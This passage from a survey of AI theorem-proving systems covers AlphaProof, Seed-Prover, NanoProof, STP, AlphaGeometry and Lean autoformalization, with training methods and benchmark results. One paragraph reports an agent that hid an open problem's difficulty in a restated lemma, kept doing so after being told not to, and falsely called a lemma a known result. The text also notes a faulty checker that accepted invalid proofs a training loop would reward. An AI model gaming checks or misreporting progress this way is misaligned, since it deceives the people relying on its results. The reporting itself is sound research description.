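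ByteDance's Seed-Prover proves lemmas first and then builds the main proof from them, so the lemmas Lean has accepted remain usable if the main argument fails. According to Ju and colleagues, ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 to call tools itself. The model can therefore consult Lean partway through a proof, which makes the distinction between whole-proof generation and stepwise search less clear.

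### Do provers reuse their lemmas?

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) tried to make a prover reuse lemmas, as mathematicians do. One component splits a theorem into lemmas, proves them and combines them into a full proof. It can retrieve earlier lemmas from a library, and it adds newly proved ones for use in later theorems. A second component, the evolver, rewrites stored lemmas to make them more general.

The library grew to more than 20,000 lemmas over the published experiments. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) reports that, in the logs, exactly one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions and none appeared in more. A search for the lemmas' names, which would catch edited copies, found no name in three or more solutions.

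A stored lemma could still help as an example to imitate. To test this, the same study gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass between problems. On a subset of miniF2F, this version performed about as well as the original. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) looked for both direct reuse and looser borrowing and found neither, but it did find that the prover used relevant lemmas within a proof. Any benefit of the design therefore probably comes from splitting up the problem at hand.

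This is weaker evidence against lemma libraries in general. Competition problems come from many unrelated topics, so a lemma from one problem is unlikely to help with another. A project that develops a single theory would be a better test, and Mathlib shows that people routinely reuse lemmas in such projects.

Sharing results makes sense between attempts at the same theorem, where the same subgoals keep coming up. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system built by Tsoukalas and colleagues, keeps these results in a cache. Before sending a subgoal to AlphaProof, it checks whether an earlier attempt has already proved or disproved exactly that subgoal.

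Finding a lemma worth proving is harder than storing one. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed attempts at open problems, they often found that the whole difficulty lay in one unproved lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. In other attempts, the agent left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result, but no such result existed. A proof sketch can therefore look almost finished even though the agent has made no progress on the hard part.

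### General agents and specialized provers

By 2026, a general-purpose language model with access to Lean could do much of what these systems did. The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus works roughly as a programmer does:

1. It starts from a Lean file with the theorem and sorry in place of a proof.
2. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file. Lean compiles it after every edit and returns any errors.
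3. When the session ends, a separate program checks that the theorem is unchanged and that no forbidden axioms have crept in. If this check fails, the agent goes back to the previous version.
4. If the file still contains sorry, the model leaves a comment on what it has learned, and a new session continues from there.

Several copies of the model run independently until one finds a proof. One bad line no longer ruins the whole attempt, because the model can fix it and keep the rest.

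*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports that on one problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, ten rounds of independent attempts failed, while an agent that kept revising its proof succeeded in five rounds. This general-purpose agent solved all twelve problems in the competition, and the specially trained Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven. The time per problem ranged from half an hour to 34 hours.

Unlike the basic agent, Tsoukalas and colleagues' full-featured agent can send individual goals to AlphaProof, and its copies share a population of unfinished sketches. Lean can't measure how promising an unfinished sketch is, so a cheaper language model ranks the sketches, seven at a time. These rankings produce scores like chess ratings. The agent favours sketches with high scores and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried, much as HyperTree Proof Search did when choosing between tactics.

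Problem 125 in a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators shows how the parts work together. It concerns the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one number of each kind have positive lower density, meaning that for all large N they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N. In a sample run, the language model predicted that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch. AlphaProof proved three of the sketch's lemmas in ten minutes but failed on the central one. The language model classified this lemma as too big and split it up, using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. AlphaProof then proved every remaining goal in under three minutes.

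The full-featured agent solved nine open Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran simpler versions on the same nine, and the basic agent solved them all. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on problem 125 and one other, but only about half as cost-efficient as the simpler agents on the rest. Adding AlphaProof, but not the shared population, to the basic agent improved efficiency on two of the six problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues discuss in detail and made little difference on the other four.

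The choice of language model mattered more. The basic agent solved none of the nine when either of two smaller models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the smaller models also failed with AlphaProof's help, so the specialized prover did not make up for a weaker planner. AlphaProof alone also solved none, though it ran in a search mode that uses less compute, without its optional additional training on variants of a problem.

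These results are limited because costs varied a lot between runs and the nine problems were the ones the full-featured agent had already solved. The comparison therefore could not reveal problems that only the basic agent would solve. But choosing those problems favoured the full-featured agent, which makes the basic agent's success more striking.

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the elaborate design because simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. Simple loops improved before they finished, as general-purpose models got better, and they expect the elaborate design's remaining advantage may shrink further. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures about integer sequences, already uses a much simpler design. Its agent has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining time and token budgets, with Lean and ordinary mathematical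 software installed.

This suggests that people building a prover should start with a strong general model and add a specialized one where it lowers the total cost. AlphaProof cost about $60 per problem, which is worth paying if it saves several hundred dollars of language model use on a hard problem, but not if the language model would have proved the same goals without it.

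## How do provers learn when few formal proofs exist?

Google DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text. Hubert and colleagues report that the next stage used human-written formal proofs from Mathlib, which contained only about 5 million tokens of tactics. Lean code from outside Mathlib doesn't do much to relieve this shortage. Kripner and Straka tried adding 64 million tokens of it from GitHub to NanoProof's training, but saw no improvement and left it out of the final version.

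NanoProof used two methods to get more out of each proof. Whenever NanoProof found a proof, a program tried deleting the proof's tactics one at a time. In a typical run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. A 30-tactic proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) was cut to three. During training, the program also renamed and reordered hypotheses at random, so that the model saw the same step in several forms.

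These measures only stretch the supply, and writing more proofs by hand is slow. But a proof assistant can check any number of attempts with little computation, so a prover can produce its own training proofs as long as it has statements to try. *Bourbaki* (2025) contrasts three responses to the shortage. ABEL, a stepwise prover, is designed to learn from very little data. Goedel-Prover's developers translate many informal problems into Lean and train a series of provers on them. In STP, a language model invents the problems.

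### Expert iteration

The simplest way to learn from a checker is expert iteration:

1. Start with a model trained on human proofs, and a set of statements that need no proofs attached.
2. Let the model attempt each statement several times, with or without a search.
3. Run the checker and keep the proofs it accepts.
4. Train the model on these proofs, usually mixed with the human ones.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

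With many attempts or a long search, a model can find a proof that it would rarely write on its first try. Training on that proof makes the model more likely to write similar ones, so it can prove harder statements in the next round.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) compared two training loops on machine-generated inequalities of graded difficulty. One retrained the model after every round of proof attempts, and the other kept sampling from the same model. With retraining, the model solved six problems at difficulty level 6, although it had never received an example proof from that level. *FormalML* (2025) reports a gain of about 20% in first-attempt success after just one round of attempts and retraining, with eight attempts at each of 88,174 problems.

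The gains from expert iteration eventually level off because the prover works from a fixed set of statements. Once it has proved the ones within reach, the rest yield no proofs to learn from. A chess program that plays against itself avoids this problem because its opponent is always as strong as it is. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes the plateau as the main weakness of expert iteration.

### Learning from failed attempts

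Expert iteration discards failures. Policy-gradient training uses them too, by raising the probability of the tokens in good attempts and lowering it for bad ones. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. An accepted proof gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. Each attempt then has an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

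Suppose Lean accepts 2 of 8 attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. An accepted attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a rejected one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The training rule also limits how much one update can change the probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference version.

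| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about proving. This happens often when the problems are too easy or too hard for the model. If the model has a 1% chance of proving a statement, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If its chance is 50%, the attempts all succeed or all fail in fewer than 1% of groups. Training therefore needs a curriculum, a supply of problems that the current model solves some of the time.

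### Rewards for single tactics

A rejected proof may contain nine good tactics and one bad one, yet GRPO gives all its tokens the same negative advantage. Lean's error messages show where the proof first went wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes a way to use this. Each tactic gets a score:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
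- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from this score and adds the result to the ordinary advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token is usually the tactic's name, such as "rw" or "refine", so it largely determines what kind of step follows.

In the example with two successes, the first token of a tactic in an accepted proof now gets 1.73 + 0.75 = +2.48. In a rejected proof, the first token of a tactic before the error gets −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88, and one at or after the error gets −0.93. Good steps in a failed proof are therefore still penalized, only slightly less than bad ones. The change is clearer when all eight attempts fail, because the ordinary advantage is then zero but the tactic scores of −0.05 and −0.1 remain, which gives the model some signal about which steps Lean rejects.

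The researchers started from a model that Dong and Ma trained. With 64 attempts per problem, ordinary GRPO raised its success rate on miniF2F by 1.2 percentage points, and adding tactic rewards raised it by 2.5, to 59.2%. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, neither made any real difference with 64 attempts, but with 32, tactic rewards gained 1.4 points and ordinary GRPO gained 0.2.

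Penalizing every tactic in a failed proof equally gave 58.7% on miniF2F with 64 attempts, and outperformed the full method with 32. Distinguishing good steps from bad ones therefore seems to explain little of the gain on that benchmark. The researchers tested only models that write Lean directly, so it is unclear how well the method would work for the stronger provers that reason at length before writing a proof.

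### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. Given a proof state, it proposes six tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search resembles HyperTree Proof Search, but it values a split goal by its hardest subgoal, as the prover by Wang and colleagues does. A goal with subgoals 3 and 7 steps from completion counts as 7 steps away rather than their sum, 10, which encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. The search favours the open subgoal that looks hardest and samples more tactics at states it visits often.

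Two later stages used most of the computing power. A TPU is Google's machine-learning chip, and a TPU day is one chip running for a day.

| Stage | Material | TPU days |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human proofs | 300,000 steps from Mathlib | about 10 |
| Translating problems into Lean | 1 million informal problems, giving 80 million formal statements | about 100,000 |
| Main reinforcement learning | those 80 million statements | about 80,000 |

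DeepMind spent more computing power on producing problems than on learning to solve them. A fine-tuned version of its Gemini language model wrote several translations of each problem, and the team repeated the process as the model improved.

Many of the translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a formal statement that a prover can try to prove or disprove. Suppose the translator drops "positive" from "x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive x". The resulting statement is false, and AlphaProof can learn by refuting it with x = −1. AlphaProof chose at random, with equal probability, whether to try to prove a statement or its negation, and learned from both kinds of success.

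A program called the matchmaker supplied the curriculum. According to Hubert and colleagues, a statement had a weight of 1 if it was new or if recent attempts had mixed results. The weight fell to 0.1 if the statement was still unsolved after eight attempts, and to 0.001 after twelve proofs in a row. The matchmaker dropped disproved statements. The search began with 250 simulations, and each recent failure raised that number by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000. This put most of the effort into problems that the prover sometimes solves, which are also the ones that would give GRPO a training signal.

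The learning step was closer to expert iteration than to GRPO. The system discarded failed attempts and trained the network to predict the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs. One tenth of each training batch still came from Mathlib. Over time the network needed much less search. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations.

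### Training on one hard problem

For problems that resisted ordinary search, Hubert and colleagues used test-time reinforcement learning, which continues the training on a single problem:

1. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. Other variants come from a program that systematically changes hypotheses and goals.
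2. Promising variants serve as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of distinct statements.
3. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original problem, with the same loop as before.
4. The training stops when the copy proves the original problem.

The easier variants give the prover partial successes that the original problem does not. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past olympiad problems and 189 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. The olympiad set has no geometry problems because Mathlib lacked the definitions for them.

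| Method | Average compute per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The shorter run of test-time training used a hundred times as much compute as the longer search, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the variants rather than the extra compute. Between 12 TPU hours and 500 TPU days, the score rose from 53.1% to 72.6% on olympiad algebra but only from 13.5% to 20.3% on combinatorics. At the 2024 olympiad, where AlphaProof helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard, each of its three proofs took two to three days of this training.

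Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups, and that more efficient methods are needed because the system takes days of computation per problem. They also note that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts. Research mathematicians add new ones, and Hubert and colleagues leave open how an AI system could learn which new concepts are interesting.

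### What NanoProof reproduces

DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's training data nor runnable code. Kripner and Straka built an open version of much of the method, including the tree search, the estimate of remaining steps, the matchmaker and the loop that trains on successful proofs. They used 96,967 statements from an existing collection rather than translating problems themselves. AlphaProof's collection was about 800 times as large. Reinforcement learning on their 1-billion-parameter network took 45 hours on four accelerators.

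NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of them with two TPU minutes per problem and no test-time training. Kripner and Straka roughly estimate that AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning alone used 17,000 times as much computing power as the whole NanoProof project. Three separate NanoProof training runs ended within half a percentage point of each other on the validation problems, so the training method is repeatable. It is less clear whether more computing power would close the gap to AlphaProof, because Kripner and Straka lacked the resources to test this.

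The faulty tool that connected NanoProof to Lean accepted 12 invalid proofs that NanoProof found on the validation problems. A training loop would reward such proofs like valid ones and so teach the model to write more of them. AlphaProof's developers guarded against this by running every finished proof through standard Lean and checking that it used only Lean's three usual axioms.

### Problems that machines invent

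Early generators of synthetic theorems applied known theorems to one another and recorded the results, so each new theorem came with a proof. A program can produce any number of theorems this way, but most are useless. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) proposed starting from a target instead. To prepare for Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), a prover would generate conjectures that might help and estimate the value of each.

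Minimo starts with a randomly initialized model and only the axioms of a field such as arithmetic or group theory. It builds conjectures token by token, allowing only tokens that keep the statement well formed. The same model then guides a tree search for proofs, and training favours conjectures that are hard but provable. Even a failed search may have proved other facts, and Minimo learns from these as if they had been the goals.

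STP starts with a language model that can already write formal proofs. The model acts as both conjecturer and prover. In *STP*, each round has four steps:

1. The conjecturer receives a known theorem with its proof and writes a related conjecture.
2. The prover attempts the conjectures, along with statements from an existing dataset.
3. The checker picks out the correct proofs, and the prover trains on them.
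4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover could only just prove, meaning that its success rate was low but not zero.

As the prover improves, barely provable conjectures become easy and stop counting, so the conjecturer has to write harder ones. During training in Lean, STP generated 51.3 billion tokens, about ten thousand times as much text as the tactics in AlphaProof's Mathlib data. It proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of machine-translated problems. The best earlier result, from expert iteration, was 13.1%.

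### Filtering out useless conjectures

The rule in step 4 removes false conjectures, which have a success rate of zero, and trivial ones, which have a high success rate. But a conjecture can also be hard simply because it is long and messy, such as an identity with forty terms, so Dong and Ma added "elegancy filters" to remove such conjectures. Chen and Li (2026) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that Minimo's conjectures similarly tend to get longer rather than deeper. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) points out that STP's conjectures also cluster around a few topics, even when the starting theorems are varied.

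Chen and Li explain both the promise of self-play and this weakness mathematically. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover of a given type would have nearly the same success rate on both. The conjecturer moves at random from known theorems to their neighbours. Suppose that, for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share of its members' links lead outside the set. Then, given some further assumptions about how provers generalize, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

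A prover could meet that standard with ever longer sums, so Chen and Li also measure diversity. They pick a theorem from the training set, take a fixed number of random steps through the network and ask how widely the possible end points are spread. If every theorem has the same number of neighbours, the measure is proportional to

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is the probability of ending at a particular theorem. If the walk always ends at the same theorem, the expression equals 1. If it is equally likely to end at any of ten, it equals 10. Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that chooses among neighbouring theorems to make this measure as large as possible. Their results depend on the assumed network, and it is uncertain how closely real mathematics resembles it.

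In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the model has a third role as a guide, which scores each conjecture by how relevant it is to an unsolved target problem and how clean and natural it looks. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The smaller model had far more chances because it trained on those problems throughout, but the result suggests that long training on a chosen set of problems can make up for a large difference in size.

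A conjecture that is useful for training may not interest a mathematician. Programs that make conjectures for people are older than neural provers. Siemion Fajtlowicz described one, Graffiti, in 1988, and *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) cites it as earlier work. Graffiti proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines) and left the proofs to mathematicians. Later versions kept an inequality only if it held for every graph in the program's collection and gave a sharper bound than existing conjectures for at least one graph. This removes false and redundant statements, but a person must still decide whether a surviving conjecture matters.

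### Does specialized training still matter?

Tsoukalas and colleagues' basic agent showed on the open Erdős problems that hard theorems no longer require a separately trained prover. But the training methods in this section also apply to general reasoning models. Hubert and colleagues note that the developers of such models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, relied on large-scale reinforcement learning too. GRPO needs only a reward for each attempt, which can come from a known numerical answer as well as from Lean.

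If a specialized prover is worth having only where it saves money, its training cost must be included. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the general model behind BFS-Prover took about two thousand times as much computation as the whole NanoProof project. This comparison overstates NanoProof's advantage, because a general model's developers can spread the cost over many other uses. A specialized prover has to recover its training cost through the theorems it proves, which is most likely when it has many similar goals to prove.

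## Why do geometry and a few other fields have provers of their own?

Olympiad geometry has many similar goals, so training a specialized prover for it has a good chance of being worthwhile. Lean also handled olympiad geometry badly. Mathlib lacked notions such as incircles and congruence, and Hubert and colleagues found many of the questions impractical even to state. At the 2024 olympiad they gave the geometry problem to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, and the others to AlphaProof.

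Another difficulty, besides the missing definitions, was that geometry problems leave many details to the diagram. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "D lies on BC", which can mean that D is anywhere on the line through B and C, on the segment between them, or strictly inside that segment. Each reading is a different statement in Lean. The problem also usually doesn't mention that B and C are different points. There were also very few geometry proofs in Lean for a model to learn from.

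### A small language and an exhaustive engine

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, did not use Lean. They built AlphaGeometry at Google DeepMind around a language that can express only a few kinds of fact about points. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, list nine: two segments can be equal, parallel or perpendicular; points can lie on one line or one circle; two angles or two ratios can be equal; and an angle or a ratio can have a given value. These nine kinds of fact cover 66% of the geometry problems set at the olympiad from 2000 to 2024.

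With so few kinds of fact, a program can apply every rule to every combination of points. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine does this in two parts. One part applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The other does algebra, treating an angle as the difference between the directions of two lines and a ratio as the difference between two logarithms, so that many facts become linear equations. For example, it deduces that b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, since b and d are each half of a + c. The two parts alternate until neither can add a fact, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

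The engine works only with the points it has, and many proofs need another one. Adding a point, line or circle that the problem doesn't mention is called an auxiliary construction. There are infinitely many possible constructions, so AlphaGeometry uses a language model to choose one. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this division of labour with the problem of proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

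1. The engine starts from AB = AC and runs out of deductions without reaching the goal.
2. The language model adds a point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again with two new facts: BD = DC, and D is on the line BC.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD now have equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal.
5. Since D is on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

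### Learning which points to add

Trinh and colleagues needed many proofs with useful added points to train the language model, so they generated them by working backwards. A program drew nearly a billion random diagrams, and the engine deduced everything it could from each. For each deduced fact, the program then traced back through the deductions to find which parts of the diagram the proof had used.

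Suppose a random diagram contains the triangle above, the midpoint D and some unrelated points. The engine deduces that the angles at B and C are equal, and tracing the proof back shows that it depends on A, B, C and D. But D isn't needed to state the theorem or draw its triangle, so the program moves D from the problem to the proof. This produces a training example whose proof starts by adding a midpoint.

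In three days on 100,000 processors, this produced about 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs added at least one point. The language model was small, with 151 million parameters. It trained first on all the proofs, then only on those with added points. None of the 30 test problems appeared in the training data.

During a proof search, the model proposes one construction at a time, and the engine reruns after each. The search keeps the 512 sequences of constructions that the model rates most likely and runs for up to 16 rounds.

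AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Trinh and colleagues estimate that an average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 and an average silver medallist 22.9. One of the 25 proofs later turned out to be wrong. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a step in the proof of a 2020 problem that assumes three points lie on a line without having established it. Lean's kernel is designed to catch such errors, but it doesn't check proofs written in AlphaGeometry's language.

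### How much did the neural network contribute?

Trinh and colleagues reported that their engine alone solved 14 of the 30 problems, so the other 11 solutions seem to be due to the language model. They also reported that Wu's method, an algebraic technique that Wu Wen-Tsün published in the 1970s, solved 10.

Algebraic methods replace points with coordinates. In the example, if B is at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y), the hypothesis AB = AC becomes (x + 1)² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², or 4x = 0. The angles at B and C have tangents y/(1 + x) and y/(1 − x), which are equal if 2xy = 0. Since 2xy is y/2 times 4x, the conclusion follows from the hypothesis, and the proof needs no midpoint. Wu's method does this systematically for many equations by eliminating variables. It can also identify the degenerate cases a theorem must exclude. But the polynomials can exhaust a computer's memory, and the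 resulting proof is hard for people to read.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, retested the method on the same 30 problems. It solved 15, including two that AlphaGeometry had missed, and solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds on a laptop. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 without a neural network.

Duan and colleagues' program added random points instead of using a language model to choose them, then reran an engine about twenty times as fast as AlphaGeometry's. They then gave the program simple rules for choosing points, based on coincidences it finds by measuring a numerical drawing of the diagram, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle.

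| Engine | How it chooses added points | Solved of 30, as first reported |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's | none added | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's | hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's | language model | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry's, with Wu's method | none added | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry's, with Wu's method | language model | 27 |
| Duan and colleagues' | none added | 15 |
| Duan and colleagues' | at random | 25 |
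| Duan and colleagues' | numerical coincidences | 28 |

The network had learned something useful, since it beat hand-written rules by seven problems on the same engine with similar computing power. But these 30 problems did not require a network, since a fast engine with a few thousand random guesses did as well. Algebra from the 1970s could also make up most of the difference between 14 and 25.

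Choosing points well matters more on harder problems. Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty. With 2,048 attempts per problem, choosing points at random solved 204 problems, and choosing them by the coincidence rules solved 263. Among the 71 problems rated from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, the figures were 13 and 29. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of the 409, but it ran with its own slower engine and a narrower search than in the original study, so that result is weak evidence about its language model.

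### From AlphaGeometry 2 to a general agent

By early 2025, AlphaGeometry 2 and the system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) had each solved all 30 problems. Researchers moved on to a set of 50, which covers every geometry problem from the 2000 to 2024 olympiads. An average gold medallist would solve 40.9 of them, and the original AlphaGeometry solved 27.

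AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the language to moving points and to linear equations between angles or lengths, which raised the share of these problems it could express from 66% to 88%. They also rewrote the engine to run over 300 times as fast, trained larger models on about 300 million theorems, and ran several searches in parallel that shared the facts they proved.

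The new engine can also handle two names for one point. Suppose lines a and b cross at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a given circle. It may be easier to take a point X′ where line a meets the circle and prove that X′ lies on b. Then X and X′ are the same point, so X is on the circle. AlphaGeometry could not express this argument because its engine assumed that all points were distinct.

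The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems, so the language models now contributed more than half of the solutions. But with only their most likely answer and no search, the models solved just two of the 26 problems that needed added points. With 32 random samples, they solved nine.

ByteDance built a similar system, Seed-Geometry, because Lean's support for geometry was still insufficient in 2025. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), Seed-Geometry trained on 230 million generated problems and solved 43 of the 50. Its language model proposes constructions that suit the diagram without being given the statement to prove, and the engine tests whether they help. The system solved the geometry problem of the 2025 olympiad in two seconds, after a person had translated the problem.

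In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Zhao, Shen and colleagues gave the engine to a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Their agent, InternGeometry, writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, then either adds a construction or proposes an intermediate claim for the engine to prove. It can do this 200 times in one attempt, keeping a running summary of what it has tried. It solved 44 of the 50 problems with 256 attempts at each.

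Its training combined reinforcement learning with a curriculum. Zhao and colleagues measured a problem's complexity by the number of steps in the engine's proof. After each round, they moved the complexity of new problems towards the level at which rewards varied most, which is where the agent succeeds about half the time. When trained on the same problems in random order, the agent scored 38. When trained only on hard problems, it scored 24, compared with 22 before reinforcement learning. Stopping the agent from proposing intermediate claims lowered the score to 35.

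InternGeometry used only 13,000 training examples, but this figure overstates its efficiency, because its language model had already learned a lot of mathematics elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues had also added theorems to the engine. A lead of one or two problems out of 50 is too small to rank the three systems. Most of the problems InternGeometry missed involve calculations that such engines can't express.

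### Inequalities

Inequalities suit a similar division of labour, but their provers can work in Lean. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, separate two kinds of step. One applies a known inequality, such as u² + v² ≥ 2uv, to part of the goal. A program can list all the ways to do this and discard those that lead to a false statement, which left only six of 162 in one problem. The other rewrites the goal in an equivalent form. There are unlimited ways to do this, so a language model suggests some. The system proved 76.3% of 161 problems, compared with 59.0% for the best purely symbolic solvers. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IneqAgent*, let a general model decide when to call a symbolic solver. The solver might show that 2x² + 2xy − 3x + y² + 9/4 is never negative by writing it as (x + y)² + (x − 3/2)², an identity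 that Lean can easily check. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent solved 175 of 186 problems, and its successful proofs cost less on average than those of the same model without the solvers.

### Do general models still need these engines?

Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, the two formal provers that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, both had a separate geometry subsystem (*Aristotle*, 2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same standard with language models that worked in natural language from start to finish, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

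A year later, general models could also prove olympiad geometry in Lean. Shen and colleagues' system, MechGeo, had one language model translate 43 past olympiad problems and another try to prove them. MechGeo proved 29 as translated and refuted the other 14, typically because the translation had left out a condition that is obvious from the diagram. One translation, for example, allowed a parallelogram whose vertices all lay on one line. After experts repaired the 14 statements, MechGeo proved them all. It also translated and proved a geometry problem from the 2026 olympiad without any repair.

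MechGeo works without a geometry engine or a special proof language, but it still relies on algebra. When a step reduces to polynomial equations, it can use a computer algebra program to find multipliers like the y/2 in the triangle example. These may be hard to find, but Lean can check them by multiplying out. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 231 statements, MechGeo proved 73. Removing the algebra program reduced this to 29, and also removing the Lean library that turns geometry into polynomials reduced it to 19.

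The choice of language model mattered about as much. On 200 of the statements, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the number of proofs from 67 to 145. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the test without algebra on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the stronger model may depend less on that help.

General models can therefore solve olympiad geometry problems without a separate geometry prover, though they still need the symbolic computation behind one. The older engines are still much faster. Duan and colleagues' program solved the 2024 and 2025 olympiad geometry problems in under 20 seconds each on ordinary processors, while MechGeo was allowed about two hours per problem. However, MechGeo produces a proof that Lean's kernel has checked.

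## How is ordinary mathematics translated into formal statements?

In statement autoformalization, a program translates only the statement of a theorem and puts the placeholder `sorry` where the proof would go. The output is often a few lines long, but writing it requires several decisions that the informal text leaves open. Geometry problems leave some conditions to the diagram, and problems without diagrams also omit information.

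### One problem, translated by hand

The first problem of the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad has two parts. Part (a) asks for all positive integers n for which 2ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 7. Part (b) asks for a proof that 2ⁿ + 1 is never divisible by 7. One Lean translation is:

```
theorem part_a (n : Nat) (hn : 0 < n) :
    7 ∣ 2 ^ n - 1 ↔ 3 ∣ n := by
  sorry

theorem part_b (n : Nat) (hn : 0 < n) :
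    ¬ 7 ∣ 2 ^ n + 1 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides", ↔ means "if and only if", and ¬ means "not".

The translator must first choose a type of number. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the hypothesis hn excludes it. Omitting hn would do no harm here, because both statements also hold for n = 0. But excluding 0 matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows a version in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers. That version compiles, but it is false because all three can be 0.

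Subtraction can also change a statement's meaning. When a subtraction of natural numbers would give a negative result, Lean returns 0, so 1 − 2 = 0. This doesn't affect part (a) because 2ⁿ is at least 1. If the problem had 2ⁿ − 3 instead, n = 1 would give 0, which is divisible by 7, and the formal version would have a solution that the original lacks. Doing the subtraction in the integers avoids this.

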